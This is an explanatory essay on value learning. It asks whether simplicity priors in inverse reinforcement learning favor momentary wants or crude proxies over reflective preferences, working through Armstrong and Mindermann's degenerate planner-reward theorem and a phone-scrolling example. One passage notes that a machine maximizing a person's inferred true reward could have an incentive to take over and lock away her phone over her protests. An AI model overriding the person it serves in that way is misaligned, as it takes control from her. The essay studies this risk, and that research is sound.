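# Do Simplicity Biases in Value Learning Favor Present Preferences over Reflective Ones?

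## What value learning is and why simplicity enters it

Value learning means inferring what people value from data about them, so that a machine can act on it. The data can be choices, clicks, driving routes, complaints or ratings of a machine's answers. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) gives the usual reason for this approach: human values seem too complex for programmers to write in by hand, so the best hope may be a machine that learns them. The same data always fit many accounts of what a person wants, so a learner needs some rule for choosing among them. An old and respectable rule is to choose the simplest account. That rule might steer a machine toward crude targets, such as pleasure or momentary wants, and away from what people would endorse after thinking things over.

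The most developed technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and the machine learns by trial and error how to get a high score. For chess, the rule can simply give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for most of what people care about, so inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function a person is pursuing from their behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for people who behave optimally. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, date economists' version of the problem to the 1980s and show that the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations.

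Both fields rely on the idea of revealed preference, that one can infer what people prefer from what they choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward function to people's judgments of a system's outputs, and in recommender systems, where many designers assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

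### One person, three accounts

Consider a woman who scrolls on her phone most evenings, regrets it most mornings, and sometimes locks the phone away.

Perhaps she seeks pleasant brain states (hedonic states). The feed gives her pleasure and regret gives her pain, so she locks the phone away when she expects the regret to outweigh the pleasure. Or perhaps she wants whatever she currently chooses. At ten at night she wants the feed, at seven in the morning she wants not to have seen it, and on the days she locks the phone away she wants it out of reach. These are her present preferences, and on this account no deeper preferences underlie them. Or perhaps she wants what she would endorse after learning more, thinking longer and resolving the conflict between what she wants in the evening and in the morning, which are her reflective preferences. An idealization procedure is a specified process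 for getting from present to reflective preferences. A well-known example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to aim AI at what people would want if they knew more and thought further.

What a helpful machine should do depends on which account it adopts. If she wants pleasure, it should find her a better feed and, once the technology exists, work on her brain directly. If she wants what she currently chooses, it should show her the feed at ten and sympathize with her at seven. If it should follow her reflective preferences, it might keep her phone away from her. It might also let her have the phone, since she could decide on reflection that an hour of scrolling is fine and her guilt was mistaken.

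Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) defines the terms needed to state this precisely. A policy $\pi$ specifies what an agent does in every situation. A reward function $R$ assigns each action in each situation a number, which is between −1 and 1 in the paper's setup. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and represents all the agent's foresight, biases and mistakes. A planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the woman's behavior if $p(R) = \pi$.

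On the reflective account, $R$ ranks sleep above the feed, and $p$ is biased toward whatever is within reach. On the account where she wants what she currently chooses, $R$ scores each choice highly at the moment she makes it, and $p$ picks the option with the highest score. On the pleasure-seeking account, $R$ scores her brain states, and $p$ predicts them shortsightedly. All three pairs produce the same policy.

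### Why behavior fits more than one account

Some of this slack would exist even if she were perfectly rational. If the reward is zero everywhere then every policy is optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, so a zero reward "explains" anything she does. Doubling every reward changes nothing either, though that is harmless, because the ranking of her options stays the same. A more troublesome case appears in Rawat and Rust's survey. Take any reward function $r$ and any function $h$ of situations, and build

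$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\,P(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

where $s$ is the current situation, $a$ the action, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the chance that $s'$ comes next, and $\gamma$ the discount on the future. The added terms pay the agent for arriving in a situation and charge the same amount for leaving it. Over time the payments cancel on average, except for the charge on the starting situation, which no action can alter. So $r$ and $r_h$ recommend identical behavior. They come apart when $P$ changes. A learner that picked the wrong one could predict the woman's evenings perfectly until someone redesigned the app.

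Experiments can narrow this down. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the learner knows how the agent plans, which is the hard part when the agent is human.

The most common model of a human planner is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses option $c$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$, where $U$ is utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity she never errs. Suppose the woman scrolls on five evenings in seven and locks the phone away on the other two. The odds of 2.5 to 1 imply that $\beta$ times the utility gap equals $\ln 2.5$, about 0.92. The gap could be 0.92 with $\beta = 1$, or 0.46 with $\beta = 2$. For every positive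 $\beta$, though, scrolling counts as her preference, and the two evenings with the locked phone count as noise.

That is a strange reading of someone who regrets the same thing most mornings. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a post on AI control, lists procrastination among the habits that do not fit a model of true preferences plus noise. If the woman's planner is instead modeled as having a constant pull toward the phone, the same five evenings and two evenings fit a reward function that ranks the locked phone higher. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the general result that, for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

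If the machine guesses the planner wrongly, it will almost always infer the wrong reward function, according to theoretical work reviewed in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes training the machine on examples of behavior paired with the known reward behind each, so that it learns the link from data. This works well on simulated robot tasks, where the experimenter knows the goal of each demonstration, but nobody has a known reward to pair with the behavior of the woman with the phone.

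Filling the gap requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a mistake or a value, which behavior alone cannot supply. In the comments on the post *What is ambitious value learning?*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah describes one such assumption, that everything people do may be mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. Shah thinks this is better than most models of human error but could still be wrong. For instance, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but they might have done better to let an AI argue with them about what they care about. In the phone example, the assumption favors whatever the woman says about her life as a whole, which probably means favoring her mornings.

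### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

A designer who would rather not choose such premises by hand can try a general rule. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the shortest program that states it. A simplicity prior gives hypotheses with shorter descriptions higher probability before any data arrive, and in the standard version a hypothesis of $k$ bits gets weight proportional to $2^{-k}$. The base of two is natural, because a fair coin tossed $k$ times spells out a given $k$-bit program with probability $2^{-k}$. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction does this for all possible programs at once. In the notation of *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), the prior probability of a string of data $x$ is

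$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $p$ is now a program rather than a planner, $|p|$ is its length in bits, and the sum runs over every program whose output on the universal computer $U$ begins with $x$. No computer can evaluate the sum, since it covers infinitely many programs, so the theory serves as an ideal and practical methods approximate it.

Because length is in the exponent, a small difference in length makes a large difference in weight. Suppose one account of the woman takes 200 bits and another takes 210. The shorter one starts with $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one. If the longer account gives twice as much probability to what she does each evening, the two have equal weight after ten evenings. If both predict every evening equally well, the ratio stays at 1,024 however long anyone watches her.

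*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the main reason to trust a simplicity prior, which is that the total error of its predictions has an upper bound proportional to the complexity of the true environment. Value learning differs from ordinary prediction here because the guarantee covers only predictions. Two accounts of the woman that predict the same behavior do equally well by that standard, even if she wants pleasure in one and a different life in the other.

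Description lengths also depend on the choice of programming language. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) gives the standard argument that enough data eventually override any difference this makes to the prior, but that holds only for hypotheses that predict different data. When two accounts predict the same behavior, the choice of language still matters, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the gap between two languages can be arbitrarily large.

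### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the worry about simplicity runs as follows.

1. Behavior underdetermines values: many planner-reward pairs fit everything a person does.
2. Where the behavior leaves a tie, the prior decides.
3. Crude proxies, meaning simple quantities such as pleasure or current choice that go along with what people value in familiar cases and come apart from it in others, have shorter descriptions than reflective preferences.
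4. So the learner settles on a crude proxy.

Behavior provably underdetermines values. If a learner has an explicit prior and only behavior as evidence, it follows arithmetically that the prior decides among the values that fit the behavior equally well. The problem is different if the designer adds a normative assumption.

The claim about description lengths is the least certain, because nobody has written the programs whose lengths it compares. Arguments about how long those programs would be are relevant, as are philosophical arguments about whether an idealization procedure yields a definite answer at all. Psychological evidence also matters. If people regularly give up pleasure for other things, the pleasure account needs exceptions to fit their behavior, and each exception makes its description longer. Studies of how values change over time help show whether reflection leads to values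 stable enough to describe.

Among sources about machines, *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* comes closest to arguing directly that simplicity favors present preferences over reflective ones. Its example is a chatbot that learns from human ratings. In the post, "what the human wants" means what the human would like if they knew all the consequences, which is harder to compute than whether the human will like a given piece of text. Whether the human will like the text also predicts the ratings better, according to the post. If so, a learner would favor that target for its fit alone, without needing a simplicity bias to choose between the two. But the post is about which values an AI would itself acquire, not how it would infer someone else's.

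The same confusion can affect tests of the conclusion. Experiments on trained systems and the record of deployed products can show whether learners end up with crude proxies. But a recommender that learns from clicks and ends up serving the woman's evening self has followed its data, which doesn't by itself show a simplicity bias. To attribute the result to simplicity, an experimenter needs a case where the learner favors the cruder account even though the reflective one fits the data equally well.

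The four steps also don't show that settling on a proxy is bad. What a simplicity prior selects, what people's reflective preferences are, and whether a machine should aim at those preferences are three separate questions. Petersen treats the choice of which values to teach as a separate, "distinctly ethical question".

### Explicit priors and trained networks

Hardly anyone who builds a working system writes down a prior such as $2^{-k}$, but a method can still assume one implicitly. Ng and Russell's early method picked the reward function under which the observed behavior beats its alternatives by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust report a later finding that this amounts to assuming a sparse reward, one that is zero almost everywhere. Sparsity is a kind of simplicity, but sparsity and short program length don't imply each other.

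Simplicity also enters through neural networks, which tend to settle on simple functions during training whether or not anyone intended it. This tendency is usually called simplicity bias, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) is one paper on the subject. According to the post on AI values, when two functions predict reward about equally well, training is more likely to find the one that is easier for a network to learn, and people's intuitions are a poor guide to which one that is.

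A theorem about explicit priors therefore does not automatically apply to networks. An explicit prior in value learning ranks hypotheses about the woman, each consisting of a planner and a reward function, whereas a network's bias ranks functions from inputs to outputs, such as from her viewing history to the next video. Such a function may contain nothing that corresponds to her values. Only experiments can show how closely the two kinds of simplicity match.

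### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much of this matters depends on how much the machine is supposed to learn. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two kinds of learner. An ambitious learner acquires a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. A narrow learner learns the subgoals someone is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a bug without creating new ones. Shah's definitions differ slightly. He describes ambitious value learning as seeking a utility function good enough for a machine to serve people better than they could serve themselves. *What is narrow value learning?* defines the narrow kind as producing the behavior people want in some limited domain, with no guarantee about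 new circumstances.

Google Maps is an example of the narrow kind. Researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to infer how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of inverse reinforcement learning in the real world. A crude proxy for what travelers value does limited harm here, because the next trip is much like the last and drivers can ignore a route they dislike. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit reward learning to narrow tasks and settings like this, where people are willing to weigh their values against one another on a single scale.

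The steps above apply most strongly to ambitious value learning, which has to act on its account of a person in the unfamiliar cases where proxies and values diverge. But a small task can be unsafe too. A program that only orders tonight's videos must still choose between what the woman wants at ten in the evening and what she wants at seven in the morning. Her preferences conflict and change with the time of day. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current methods of training language models on human preferences for treating those preferences as homogeneous and static.

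Christiano doubts that a unified notion of "what I want" exists in many of the cases an ambitious learner would have to settle, and thinks the narrow approach may go further than it first appears. A machine that had learned only someone's short-term aims might still help them deliberate, by catching errors they would recognize as errors, and the outcome of that deliberation could then define what they value. The machine would need a description of the deliberative process instead of having to infer reflective preferences from behavior, and that description could be much shorter than a list of the resulting preferences.

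## What a simplicity prior selects when behavior is fully known

Armstrong and Mindermann supposed that a machine already knows a person's entire policy and how the world responds to every action. The machine can then predict everything the person will do, so if it misjudges what they value, the cause can't be too little observation. Its only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

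In their model, each situation leads to exactly one action. The day of the week can count as part of the situation, so the model can describe the woman with the phone even though she scrolls only on some evenings. Suppose she locks the phone away on Sundays and Wednesdays, when she has an early meeting the next day, and scrolls on the other five evenings. On the mornings after scrolling, she says she wishes she hadn't. Her policy includes all of this behavior, including the complaints, as well as what she would do if the app changed or if someone offered her a thousand dollars to delete it.

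### Any reward function fits any behavior

For any reward function and any policy $\pi$, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function, because a planner can return $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The woman might value sleep above everything, or the feed, or something unrelated to her behavior, such as the number of pigeons in Oslo. Each of these reward functions fits her behavior perfectly when combined with a planner that follows her timetable whatever the reward function.

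This is worse than the ambiguity about rational agents' rewards, most of which goes away once a learner has observed the agents in enough different environments. Here, even knowing what the woman does in every environment doesn't rule out any reward function.

The potential damage is large. The regret of a policy under a reward function is the difference between the best achievable score and the score that the policy gets. If the machine itself now follows some policy $\pi$, then

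$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. The proof uses the reward function $R$ with the largest gap, $M$, between the scores of its best and worst policies. Reversing the sign of $R$ reverses the sign of every policy's score. The machine's regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ therefore add up to $M$, so at least one must be $M/2$ or more.

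Suppose the machine controls the woman's phone for two evenings. Under one reward function, a locked evening is worth 1 and a scrolling evening −1. Under the other, the values are swapped. If the machine locks the phone on both evenings, its regret is 0 under the first function and 4 under the second. If it locks the phone on only one evening, its regret is 2 under both, and no other plan has a lower maximum regret.

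Tom Everitt and colleagues had published the bound in 2017, for machines whose reward signal is corrupted. A NeurIPS referee who read a draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper saw little new in it and advised them to emphasize simplicity instead. The paper's surprising claim is that a simplicity prior doesn't help here. Such a prior usually makes results of this kind go away, because it rules out the contrived hypotheses.

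### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs that fit any policy but that nobody would accept as an account of a person.

- The indifferent planner with zero reward, $(p_\pi, 0)$. The planner turns every reward function into the woman's actual timetable. On this account she values nothing. She scrolls on Mondays and locks the phone away on Wednesdays because that is what she does.
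- The greedy planner with a reward for whatever she does, $(p_g, R_\pi)$. The planner picks the action that scores highest right now. $R_\pi$ gives 1 to the action she actually takes and 0 to every other action. Scrolling scores 1 on Monday and 0 on Wednesday, and complaining scores 1 on Tuesday morning.
- The greedy pair with both signs reversed, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. The planner picks the action that scores lowest, and whatever she does scores −1. On this account she hates everything she does, and does it because she always picks the worst option.

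All three pairs predict her behavior perfectly, but they lead a machine to treat her differently. With the indifferent pair, the machine has no reason to do anything for her. With the greedy pair, it helps her do what she was going to do anyway. With the reversed pair, it tries to stop her by taking away the feed on Monday and the lockbox on Wednesday.

### Why the degenerate pairs are short

The paper measures simplicity by description length, written $K_L(p, R)$ for a pair described in the programming language $L$. Take the shortest pair that fits the woman's behavior, whatever it may be, and call it $(p^*, R^*)$. A programmer can turn it into the indifferent pair as follows:

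1. Run $p^*$ on $R^*$, which gives the policy $\pi$.
2. Wrap $\pi$ in a planner that ignores its input and returns $\pi$.
3. Attach the zero reward function.

None of these steps requires knowing anything about the woman, so the added code is the same for everyone. If it never takes more than $c$ bits, then

$$K_L(p_\pi, 0)\ \le\ K_L(p^*, R^*) + c$$

The greedy pair needs a different wrapper, which returns 1 when an action matches $\pi$ and 0 otherwise, and a planner that searches for the action with the highest score. That search takes little more than a loop, a comparison and somewhere to store the best action so far. The reversed pair adds two minus signs. So all three pairs are within $c$ bits of the shortest description, however complicated the woman is, because a degenerate pair can run the complicated account of her as a subroutine and keep only its output.

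Reversing both signs in any pair, including a sensible one, leaves the behavior unchanged. If $(p, R)$ is a good account of the woman, then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behavior and is about equally long. The reversal may need no extra code, since engineers often write down a loss to minimize instead of a reward to maximize, and neither program is longer. If a learner described the woman as minimizing some quantity and then gave that quantity to a machine to maximize, the machine would pursue the opposite of what she values.

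Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't remove the problem. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones seems to count against the greedy pair, which runs the whole policy once for every action it considers, but the indifferent pair runs the policy only once. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the greedy pair avoids the penalty if the planner can read the reward function's source code and take a shortcut. Limiting only the planner's complexity does not rule out the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward function's complexity does not rule out the indifferent pair. Even if the planner and reward function had to be about equally complex, a learner could use the indifferent pair on weekdays and the greedy pair at weekends.

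### How much depends on the programming language

The result is false for some programming languages. For example, one could design a language in which the single symbol 0 encodes the sensible account of the woman and every other pair takes a million bits. A simplicity prior based on that language would select the sensible account, but designing the language requires already knowing that account.

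The paper handles this with a definition. A language is $c$-reasonable if the constructions above add at most $c$ bits, and it is reasonable if $c$ is one "that we feel is intuitively low enough", but the paper gives no number. The referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft had complained that a similar constant could be large and asked for an upper bound.

The size of $c$ matters a great deal because the prior depends exponentially on length. If $c$ is 30, the inequality allows the indifferent pair to have as little as a billionth of the shortest pair's weight. So the proof puts the degenerate pairs near the top of the ranking but doesn't show that they rank above the sensible pair. If the sensible pair were the shortest of all, a simplicity prior might favor it over the indifferent and greedy pairs by a wide margin, though its sign-reversed version would still have a similar weight.

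### Is the sensible account longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable pair of planner and reward function is not close to the shortest pair that fits the behavior. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about rationality. Nobody can define that agreement formally, and a formal definition would nearly solve the whole problem, so their case for the conjecture is mostly qualitative.

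They start with how much detail a reasonable account must contain. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of such a person has to imply how strong the bias is in each case, not just mention anchoring. Likewise, a reasonable account of the woman implies how much she lost by scrolling on Monday and whether locking the phone away on Wednesday was overcautious. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, she never loses anything by her choices, and under the reversed pair, she always loses the same amount.

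This argument is weak on its own. Human behavior is complicated too, and the shortest account that produces it may also be complicated. If the woman's brain runs something like a planner on something like a reward function, the shortest program for her behavior might do the same, and the sensible planner-reward pair would then add no length.

The same wrapping trick works in physics. It produces a theory with an empty starting state and a single law that everything happens exactly as it did. This silly theory is almost as short as the best one, but physicists don't worry about it because they expect the true laws to be the shortest way to generate the universe's history. They can also test a division into laws and starting conditions by running a new experiment. No experiment on the woman's behavior could distinguish between the pairs, because her policy already includes the result of every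 such experiment and all the pairs agree on those results.

A better argument for the conjecture is that human judgments about rationality vary. The paper cites a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. It also cites work on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also change how people describe their own values.

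So one policy can have several reasonable decompositions. The woman's mother may think the scrolling is a weakness, while her friend thinks the guilt is the real mistake. Specifying the mother's account rather than the friend's takes additional information about the mother. At most one of the two accounts can be the shortest, and if one is, neither the mother nor the friend would consider the reasons relevant.

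The last argument is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer values from behavior and haven't found one. Their failure is some evidence that none exists, but many short answers have taken centuries to find. The complexity assumption is still a conjecture, although the referee, who had called an early version strong and unjustified, found a later explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

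### What this means for pleasure and present preferences

None of the degenerate pairs involves pleasure. A hedonic account of the woman needs a program that identifies pleasant brain states and a planner that turns the pursuit of those states into what she actually does in the evenings. The theorem gives no reason to expect a learner to arrive at this account. The learner could pair pleasure with the indifferent planner, which fits any reward function, but it could also pair her reflective preferences with that planner. Between these two, a simplicity prior would favor the shorter reward function, but a reward function of zero is shorter than either.

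The greedy pair is closer to the worry about momentary wants. $R_\pi$ is pure revealed preference. On this reading, she wants whatever she does and never makes a mistake, so even a video she taps by accident counts as one she wanted.

Economists have a version of this for people whose choices vary. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If the woman scrolls on five evenings in seven and the learner ignores which evenings they are, scrolling gets $\ln(5/7)$, about −0.34, and locking the phone away gets $\ln(2/7)$, about −1.25. These rewards fit her behavior exactly, and her behavior is optimal for them. But they mix what she values with what she expects to happen next. She locks the phone away because of the morning meeting, yet the formula assigns the reward to the locking itself. A learner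 trained only on her past evenings would therefore predict that she would keep locking the phone away after the meetings stopped.

Even so, $R_\pi$ isn't quite what most people would call present preferences, which include what someone says they want. When the woman says on Tuesday that she regrets Monday, $R_\pi$ rewards her for saying so but doesn't count her regret as evidence of what she wants.

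It also can't detect manipulation. Suppose the company redesigns the app and she starts scrolling seven evenings a week. Her policy always included what she would do with the new app, so $R_\pi$ gives maximum reward to scrolling on all seven. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar case in an appendix, in which a person follows one policy normally and another after a machine has intervened. Two accounts fit this behavior. In one, the person is rational throughout, and the intervention led them to situations in which they want something different. In the other, the person is rational only when left alone, so their values stayed the same and the machine overrode them.

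Even inferring the right reward function carries a risk, according to the appendix. An irrational person gets less of what they value than they could, so a machine that maximizes their true reward function has an incentive to take over. If the woman's reflective preferences rank sleep above the feed, a machine maximizing them would have an incentive to lock the phone away over her protests.

The result partly supports the claim that simplicity favors crude targets. A simplicity prior ranks act-by-act revealed preference near the top, but it also ranks valuing nothing and hating everything there. A learner that ended up with the woman's momentary wants would therefore have been lucky to avoid a worse result.

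### Normative assumptions

People routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Because the theorem applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observation. They compare this to David Hume's point that no set of facts implies what ought to be without a premise about what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the comparison to current methods of training chatbots, all of which learn from descriptive data such as human rankings and corrections.

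Banning the three degenerate pairs by name takes very little code, but it leaves similar ones, such as the mixture that uses the indifferent pair on weekdays and the greedy pair on weekends. A useful assumption has to specify something about what values or mistakes look like.

Some assumptions that single out one set of rewards look harmless but can make the estimates wrong. In the standard economic model, a woman who chooses between scrolling and locking her phone away on each of seven evenings has fourteen unknown rewards, but her behavior reveals only seven probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe the usual fix, which is to assume that the reward for one action in each situation is known. An economist might set the reward for locking the phone away to zero on every evening. If the planner, the discount rate and how the world works are also known, the other seven rewards can be calculated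 exactly. But if locking the phone away is worth more to her on evenings before a meeting, the estimated rewards for scrolling will be wrong even though the model fits her behavior perfectly.

One can also assume the reward and infer the rest. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, then inferred what the servers believed about their chances with each direction of serve. This is convincing because everyone agrees on what a tennis player is trying to do, whereas there is no such agreement on what the woman wants from her evenings.

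### Do people's own statements escape the theorem?

An obvious solution seems to be for the learner to believe the woman when she complains on Tuesday that Monday was a mistake.

But speech is behavior, so her policy already includes it. The greedy pair explains the complaint as something she wanted to say. That explanation would fit just as well if she complained to impress her partner. *The Specification Trap* makes the same point about choosing one option over another, which may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the machine. A learner can't conclude that it was a mistake from her saying so without a premise about when people are right about themselves. More questions can't supply that premise, because the same doubt applies to her answers.

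Statements greatly reduce how much a designer has to assume. Once the designer adopts the premise "Believe what she says about her mistakes unless there is a specific reason not to," her statements can supply thousands of details. Otherwise, the designer would have to describe her biases one at a time. The theorem shows that this premise can't be derived from behavior, but it can be short.

A person may say at ten in the evening that she has earned an hour of videos, and say the opposite at seven. Someone has to decide which of her statements count, and that is close to deciding between her present and reflective preferences. Someone also has to decide what to ask her. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so choosing which few to ask about already requires a theory of what values are.

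### Looking inside the person

The theorem covers behavior but not evidence about how someone arrives at it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confident manner that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure in her head would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose.

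Armstrong later developed this idea into a research agenda, which he explained in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The agenda builds on what Armstrong calls partial preferences. A person imagines a small piece of the world, such as a trip to the movies with or without a friend, and labels one version as better without considering the rest of the universe. In the phone example, the woman might imagine tomorrow's meeting and prefer being rested to being tired. A minute later, she might imagine the next video and prefer watching it to skipping it.

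The agenda then combines these pieces into one utility function. By default, it adds together preferences about the world, since few of them are exact opposites. Preferences about what kind of person to be, such as the woman's wish to be someone who doesn't need a lockbox, are more fragile, so it combines them without sacrificing too much of any one. Preferences about preferences can override these defaults. Armstrong includes a default for nearly every case so that the procedure will produce an answer even for people with no strong views about how to resolve conflicts among their preferences.

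The result would fall between present and reflective preferences. It starts from what a person wants at a given time and lets their own higher-order wishes revise it, but it doesn't aim for reflective equilibrium, the state in which principles and particular judgments agree. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong argues that completely flat preferences reach that state very easily, and that pushing toward it risks excessive simplicity and the loss of things people value. A flat preference is the same zero reward function, which here could result from simplifying preferences too much.

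As Armstrong acknowledges, this approach still relies on the normative assumption that what someone wants is what they label as better in their mental models. A machine would also have to work out what the symbols in a person's head refer to, without the helpfully named variables that the programs in the poker example have.

### Later theorems

Research since then has mostly studied how much a learner can recover when it is given part of the answer. The standard assumption is that the person plans well apart from random noise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, under this assumption, no amount of data lets the learner distinguish a reward function $r$ from the variants $r_h$ described earlier, whose added rewards cancel out. These variants are a much smaller family than the set of all possible reward functions, and the narrowing comes entirely from the assumption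 about planning.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume less in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Their learner watches several imperfect people who share the same true reward function, and someone declares an upper limit on how far each person's behavior falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function that respects all the limits, so adding another person can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove that a varied enough group can narrow the set to the reward functions that make the right behavior optimal, even if nobody in the group behaves nearly optimally.

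The declared limit is a normative assumption expressed as a number. To apply the method to the woman, someone would have to say that her evenings lose at most, say, a tenth of what she could get, before knowing what she wants. Her friends who keep their phones in the kitchen would count as evidence only if they want the same things she does. A constant reward function is a degenerate answer, but it satisfies every limit no matter how many demonstrators there are, so Kim and colleagues have to add further conditions to exclude it.

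When several reward functions remain possible, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option with the best worst-case result across them. This makes sense if the remaining reward functions broadly agree, but it achieves little if every reward function remains, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. In the two-evening example, this rule locks the phone on one evening and not the other, which is wrong half the time whatever she values.

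A result about impatience is especially relevant to the woman. People seem to discount the future hyperbolically, giving a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, so the near future looms large. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym, with $k = 1$. Buying the membership is worth −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. Seen from home, the whole plan is worth

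$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1$$

which is better than staying home at 0, so they buy the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and they go home. Someone who buys a lockbox for a phone and then leaves it open is in much the same position.

Skalse and Abate prove that when people's preferences reverse over time, their behavior generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the optimal policy, even if the learner knows exactly how they discount. They also note that there are several ways to define the best policy for such people. For example, someone may want to exercise when buying a gym membership but want to go home once they are a member.

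Guessing the planner wrongly can also cause serious errors. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of how people behave can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also report an earlier theorem by Skalse and Abate that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to find the right policy only if people take the best action more often than any other. The woman scrolls on five evenings in seven, so the usual method has that guarantee only if scrolling is what's best for her.

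## Comparing pleasure, present wants and reflective wants by description length

The theorem about degenerate pairs assumes a machine with complete information about what a person would do. Real learners have a limited record of choices and must predict the rest, so they may favor an account of the woman with the phone because it is short or because it predicts well. If a designer has somehow excluded the degenerate pairs, the learner must then choose among pleasure, present wants and reflective wants.

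### The two-part code

The standard way to trade shortness against accuracy is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019). It treats learning as compression. The learner describes its data in two parts, first a hypothesis $H$ and then the data $D$ encoded with the help of $H$. It picks the hypothesis with the smallest total

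$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $L$ is a length in bits.

Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to describe but may miss most of the points, so the learner must also record how far off each one is. A curve through all $n$ points leaves no errors to record but can need $n$ coefficients. A fairly simple curve with small errors usually gives the shortest total description.

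When a hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, the second part has length $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$. An event with a probability of one half takes 1 bit to encode, and one with a probability of one quarter takes 2 bits. Minimizing the total is therefore the same as starting from a simplicity prior with weights $2^{-L(H)}$ and picking the most probable hypothesis after seeing the data.

The length of the hypothesis still depends on the choice of language. Grünwald explains that practical versions of the method use a restricted language, such as one that describes only polynomials, in which a computer can always find the shortest description. Nobody has such a language for human motives.

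### The phone example in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the woman repeatedly chooses among scrolling the feed, reading a book, calling her sister and going to bed. Without a model of her behavior, a learner needs 2 bits to record each choice.

The pleasure account takes 100 bits to state and 0.9 bits per choice, which means it gives the option she picks a typical probability of 54 percent. The account of her present wants takes 300 bits to state, because it has to describe how her wants vary with the hour and her mood. (Saying only that she wants whatever she chooses would be shorter, but it would predict nothing.) This account takes 0.7 bits per choice, a typical probability of 62 percent. The reflective account takes 500 bits to state and 0.65 bits per choice, a typical probability of 64 percent.

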